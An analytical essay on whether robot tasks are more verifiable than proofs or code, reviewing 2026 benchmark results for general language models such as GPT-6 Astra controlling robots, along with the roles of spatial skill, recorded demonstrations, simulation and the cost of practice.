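A proof assistant's kernel can only accept or reject a proof. Other checks allow partial credit: an expert can give it to an incomplete prose proof, a program can pass some of its tests, and an observer can credit a robot for each stage it completes. A simulator can measure the distance remaining to the goal at every moment, which makes it the best of these sources of continuous reward.

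Resetting costs almost nothing except on a real robot, where someone has to put the objects back.

Prose proofs have the smallest specification gap because the expert reads the problem in the language its author used and can object if the proof answers a different question. A formal statement may mistranslate the problem, although a short one is easy to inspect. Someone watching a robot can notice a broken glass that no rule mentioned, but can't see that a shelf will fall next month. In software, hidden tests miss much of what maintainers want. Simulated checks of a robot's work have the same weakness, and their results may not carry over to a real robot.

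The columns add up to 18 points each for formal proofs and simulated robots, 16 for tested software, 14 for prose proofs and 12 for real robots. The tie at the top is misleading because the totals weight all seven conditions equally. The simulator is as good as Lean on speed, scale and resets, which matter most to a developer who needs a million attempts, but it is among the worst on the specification gap, which matters most to someone who has to live with the robot.

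### Where the claim holds

Whether robot tasks are more verifiable depends on what "verifiable" means and on which kind of proof is the comparison.

Simple robot tasks with visible results are more verifiable than theorems if "verifiable" means that an untrained person can recognize success. Robot tasks are also more verifiable if the word means that a check can grade incomplete attempts more finely, but only when the comparison is with a proof assistant's kernel. Many robot tasks are easier to verify than a prose proof of a new theorem even by the usual standards of speed and effort, since glancing at a shelf takes less time than reading 100 pages of algebra.

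A real robot's task is less verifiable than a formal proof if verifiability means how cheaply, quickly, reliably and automatically someone can judge attempts. The gap is wider if the definition includes the cost of making attempts, as Karpathy's does, or if it depends on how many future cases one successful check covers. A simulated robot's task is about as verifiable as a formal proof if the question is whether a simulated cup reached a simulated shelf, but less verifiable if the answer has to hold in a real kitchen.

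The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy-to-verify" and "hard-to-verify" to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since hard-to-verify tasks differ in many ways. One commenter wants to separate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to verify from the other hard cases, and expects AI to automate the resource-intensive ones much sooner. Loading a dishwasher is one of these, so more robots, faster resets and better simulators should all help. They wouldn't resolve the difficulty with tidying a room, which is that people must first decide what counts as tidy.

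## Have robots improved as the thesis predicts?

If AI improves fastest where attempts take little effort to run and judge, robots should have become good at moving around before they became good at handling objects. Simulators reproduce walking and driving well enough for a policy to practice in them and have each attempt checked instantly. Among handling tasks, robots should have improved faster with rigid objects than with soft ones, which are harder to simulate. They should also have improved faster in warehouses than in homes, because in a warehouse the next item arrives without anyone resetting the scene.

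Robots' abilities in early 2026 fit this order fairly well. In a February survey, Epoch AI assessed how close the best available robot was to doing each of 14 tasks in ordinary use.

| Stage | Navigation | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Underwater inspection | Picking varied items in a warehouse |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building | None |
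| Works in the lab | None | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with serious limits | None | Connecting cables in a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out trash |
| Early research | None | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots were doing all three navigation tasks outside the lab, but only one of the eleven handling tasks. Epoch AI gives three reasons for the gap. A robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass, it doesn't have to manage contact forces as it moves around, and the navigation skills it learns in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. Only the last reason concerns how easily robots can make many attempts. The other two would make navigation easier no matter how success was checked, so we can't tell from the survey how much of navigation's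 lead comes from verifiability.

Laundry has the same problem. A folded napkin is as quick to judge as a folded pair of jeans, but robots were far better at napkins. A robot from the company Dyna folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4 percent success and no human help. Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Napkins suit practice because they are all alike and a bad fold can be shaken out quickly, but they are also easier to fold.

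One result goes against the prediction about soft objects. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99 percent reliability at human speed. A factory can repeat the same insertion thousands of times, which may matter more than whether a simulator can model the cable.

### General models take the controls

Epoch AI expected general language models to play a growing role in the thinking parts of robot tasks, such as deciding where objects belong. Researchers had used them this way since 2022. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system in which a language model split "clean up the spill" into steps like finding a rag, and other software moved the robot. A year after SayCan, Google built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, by further training a language model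 on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output the gripper's position itself. RT-2's largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

Language models without such training were still poor at direct control in July 2026. Anthropic tested them on balancing a pendulum, making legged robots walk and grasping objects with an arm. They mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

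The week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The model watched through a camera, reviewed each painting and adjusted its strokes for the next. Williams calls the fifth version "astonishingly good". GPT-6 Astra could specify exactly where the gripper should go, which earlier general models had done badly. It was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that had led the ten policies in the pen-capping tests.

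机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) explains that the model chose positions for the gripper, while ordinary software handled the lowest level of control by working out the joint angles. When someone had the model control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it couldn't respond fast enough and the robot ran for only five seconds.

### Blocks, bread and T-shirts

In the first tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at placing objects than at fitting them together. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心.

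Results in simulation were much better. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) quotes Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, as saying that all of his lab's benchmarks reached about 99 percent overnight once the lab put GPT-6 Astra into its robot framework. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O’Shei, 2026) cites a lower figure from an Nvidia study, in which an agent running the model succeeded 74.8 percent of the time on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialized robot models. Both Astra results are far above the 2 out of 20 for the puzzle piece, but neither account includes a simulated test that matches that task, so part of the difference may come from easier tasks.

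The best evidence of progress on real robots comes from Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a protocol in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. Six identical stations can finish these 480 trials in a day. People label the completed steps, failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate across the tasks was 19.6 percent. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent.

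With that many trials, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gain of 21.6 points. The new model gained 27 percent of the points that the old one had missed, close to GPT-6 Astra's 33 percent on the better of the two coding tests compared earlier. The improvement was broad, although almost a quarter of it came from one task, picking up bread with tongs, where success rose from 10 to 90 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope, and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

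These results don't follow the order the thesis suggests. Ropes and shirts are among the hardest things to simulate, and each attempt needs a real robot and a person to judge it. The robot also had no sense of touch. It had to wait an average of 10.1 seconds for each prediction, down from 15, so it could make only about six decisions a minute.

XDOF has a commercial interest in such tests. Kryden's *The data shortage is now a business* reports that XDOF sells robot data and evaluation to 20 customers, including several unnamed leading AI labs. A lab that bought recordings from XDOF could have trained on movements by similar robots, which would help it on Ember-0. But other tests also found large gains. 量子位 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place within a day in RoboColosseum's rankings for one type of arm.

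### Ten tasks with equally good checks

A benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis comes close to holding verifiability constant. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each task has a precise test of success. When the robot makes coffee, for example, at least 150 milliliters of water must pass through the filter, with no more than 5 percent spilled. Completing part of a task earns partial credit.

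A model gets five practice attempts at a task, each in a new scene. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then tries the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Its practice attempts are checked, but its weights don't change.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal without difficulty. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

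A simulator can check whether a dish is in a rack about as easily as it can check the position of a bead on an abacus, and it can reset both instantly. Verifiability therefore can't explain why models succeed at one task every time and at the other almost never. But the thesis is about training, and a model may not have been trained on either task. If a developer trained a model on all ten tasks, the thesis would predict rapid improvement on all of them. However, no model has ever completed the laundry task, so for that task at least, the first successes would have to come from somewhere other than the model's own attempts.

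### The speed of progress

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into one index. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject. The index uses chess-style ratings to estimate the odds that one policy will score higher than another on the same benchmark. For two years, the best policy's odds against π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds against π0 are about 100 to 1.

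The faster trend depends on very few releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days in November, roughly three quarters of the gain over three months. Before that, the lead over π0 had stayed near 20 to 1 for weeks. Odds of 100 to 1 mean that the robot almost always does better than π0, but it could still fail most of the time.

Playground's simpler measures still show a real change. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in three months. Policies made no measurable progress on tasks that need precision in the year to August, but in the next three months the leading policy's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. GPT-6 Astra's failure with the puzzle piece in September is therefore probably a poor guide to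 what the newest models can do.

The two leaders are general language models. Dedicated robot models have kept improving, but only at the older, slower rate. This is some evidence against a simple version of the thesis, because robot companies are the ones known to run and check large numbers of robot attempts.

### Skills learned elsewhere

A general model could have learned much of what it needs for robotics from digital work. It can control a robot by writing programs, and developers can check programs with tests. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings, so models with higher coding scores usually had higher robot ratings.

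The newest models are better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to the language models released before October and found that GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above it and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above. Their odds are therefore about nine times and three times, respectively, what their coding scores suggest. Adding a measure of general ability to the comparison hardly changed the result.

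| Change of model | Average coding percentile | Gain in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 |

Google's model improved much more at coding and much less with robots. Something other than coding must have helped OpenAI's model.

An experiment at the data company Toloka also suggests that coding isn't the main skill involved. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using GPT-6 Astra to control a two-armed robot. In the harder test, the robot had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. It succeeded in 30 percent of 20 scenes when GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that located the objects and planned the movements, and in 90 percent when the model looked at the camera images and chose the movements itself. The program usually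 identified the right object but failed on unusual shapes such as clamps, because the model had to foresee every case when writing it.

Toropov's result also shows that a score depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot, as Anthropic found in July. Some of the apparent progress since September may come from people learning to connect the models. That can't easily explain the gap between two models that were tested on the same 16 tasks in Ember-0 two months apart, unless XDOF changed its setup in between.

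Spatial reasoning is a more likely explanation than coding. GPT-6 Astra had just gained 75 percent of the remaining points on a test of computer-aided design, and Williams writes that its 3D models of a house and a car transmission led people to try it on robots. Skill at using a computer may have helped too. To click a button, a model has to find it in an image and give its position, much as it must find a cup before it can tell a gripper where to go. Developers can check both skills automatically, since a program can measure a 3D part or test whether a click opened the right menu. Playground controlled for coding and general ability but not for spatial skill, so its results leave this explanation open.

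### Recordings of robots and people

In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) argues that large amounts of data have driven most of AI's progress, and that robotics has no comparable supply. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of internet text, and Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. No similar public stock of robot recordings exists, so people have to make them.

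The usual method is teleoperation, where a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the cameras and the joints. The model learns to predict the person's next movement from the images and the robot's state. The recordings match what the robot can physically do, but every hour of them requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel the object, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. 机器之心 writes that OpenAI once closed its robotics team because such data cost too much.

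Potter mentions that knowing enough about correct behavior to score an attempt is an alternative to having correct examples. Scoring is the approach favored in the thesis, and it matters more in robotics because examples are so scarce.

Vedder, who expects reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes to make robots reliable, attributes the September jump to training on recordings. He writes, without citing a source, that GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its type whose initial training included both teleoperation and first-person video. If he is right, the model learned its first robot skills largely by imitation, and its output was checked only against what a person or robot did next.

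Training on video recordings would explain why GPT-6 Astra could place a block but not fit a puzzle piece, because video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. A lack of touch sensors would explain this equally well.

The companies that specialize in collecting robot data don't lead Playground's index, which suggests that robot data alone doesn't decide the outcome. The general models may combine some robot data with far more knowledge from elsewhere. O'Shei also cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who says that robotics companies on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce. Benchmarks with ordinary objects on a table would not reveal that advantage.

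### Practice that nobody has described

Playground says that AI companies have probably begun to fine-tune their models specifically for robots, but that public results can't yet identify the cause of the gains. Such fine-tuning could include reinforcement learning in simulation, where a program would check millions of attempts. If that produced the gains, they would strongly support the thesis.

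OpenAI had the means to pursue robotics. 徐 reports that the company leased 200,000 square feet in the San Francisco Bay Area for robotics in March 2026 and advertised many more robotics jobs in September. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams. According to O’Shei, OpenAI is betting that robotics no longer needs its own kind of model. The researchers may now be adding robot tasks to the main models' training, or those models may have improved so much without such tasks that a separate team seemed pointless.

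OpenAI's announcements don't settle whether robots have improved as the thesis predicts. In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI credits "years of research and big bets" in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity but none on robotics, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly praised the new model's robot results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed whether its latest model was trained on robot tasks, in simulation or otherwise.

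The pattern of successes is some evidence that the models were not trained heavily in ordinary simulators. Such training should help most with rigid objects, but GPT-6.2 Astra made striking progress with a rope and a T-shirt on real arms. No model could get laundry into a simulated washing machine or reliably put a dish in a rack, though both are obvious exercises for a company building simulated household tasks. The evidence is weak because World Labs has trained policies to handle cables in simulation, and because a humanoid that has to walk and use three-fingered hands is much harder to control than a pair of fixed arms.

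Some observations would separate the explanations better than benchmark totals do.

| If the gains came mainly from | Then we should see |
|---|---|
| Spatial skill learned in digital work | Robot ratings that follow scores in 3D design and computer use, even for models with no robot data |
| Recordings of people and robots | Large gains on movements common in such recordings, and small ones on unusual robots |
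| Practice in simulation | Larger gains in simulated tests than in real ones, and on rigid objects than on soft ones |
| Practice on real robots | Very high reliability on a few tasks and types of robot, and much less elsewhere |

Outsiders can look for these patterns by inventing new tasks, ranking them by how well simulators handle them and testing each new model. AI companies could give a clearer answer by training two versions of one model, with and without robot tasks, and publishing both results.

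### Checks on robots and checks on other work

We know that checking a robot's own attempts improved its performance on a few tasks. Physical Intelligence and Humanoid measured the same policy before and after practice on laundry, boxes, bottles and totes, and it improved each time. Physical Intelligence says it added this step because, with demonstrations alone, it is easy to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

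No one has published a comparison like that for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its score of 41.2 percent on Ember-0 is within the range that Physical Intelligence says a robot can reach without practice. The tasks differ, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but the model could have got this score without secret robot training.

If the improvement came from practice on code, 3D models and computer use, verifiability helped robots indirectly, through skills that spread from checkable work to other work. Earlier evidence had shown only limited spread of this kind. This explanation would not support the claim that robot tasks are easy to verify, because the useful checks would have been on digital work. The slower progress of dedicated robot models fits this explanation, although those models are also much smaller and used less computation.

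### The price of an attempt

Language models are slow and expensive robot controllers. Playground reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, which works out to about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Toropov's simpler sorting task cost about $5 per attempt.

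Playground calculates that if progress since September continues for a year, the best model will complete 90% of those hardest tasks, taking about three minutes and $12 for each. At the pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter of them. The first forecast deserves little confidence because it extrapolates from less than three months of data, most of it from two releases. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, is even more optimistic. 徐 reports that he thinks robots may be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

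Several researchers told Williams that such models will not simply take over. Zeyu Shen of Princeton pointed out that GPT-6 Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. A robot can pause for ten seconds while sorting toys, but not while trying to catch a falling glass. Shen also noted that the model is far too large to run on a robot, which would still need a small model of its own in case the connection failed.

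A success rate of one in ten is high enough for a robot to learn from practice. Physical Intelligence used 1,200 attempts to correct how its robot handled shirt collars. At $11.50 and three minutes each, the same number of attempts would cost $13,800 and take 60 hours of robot time, not counting resets or the computation for training. A company could easily afford that for one valuable task. A thousand tasks would cost $13.8 million and take 60,000 hours, or 25 days with 100 robots running nonstop. People would also have to reset and judge 1.2 million attempts.

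General models may reduce that cost by building the simulations. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which Lingxiao Guo gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. The model worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene and estimated its physical properties, producing a simulation that could replay the robot's movements and the contacts between objects. Williams expects roboticists to use the model this way whether or not it controls robots directly.
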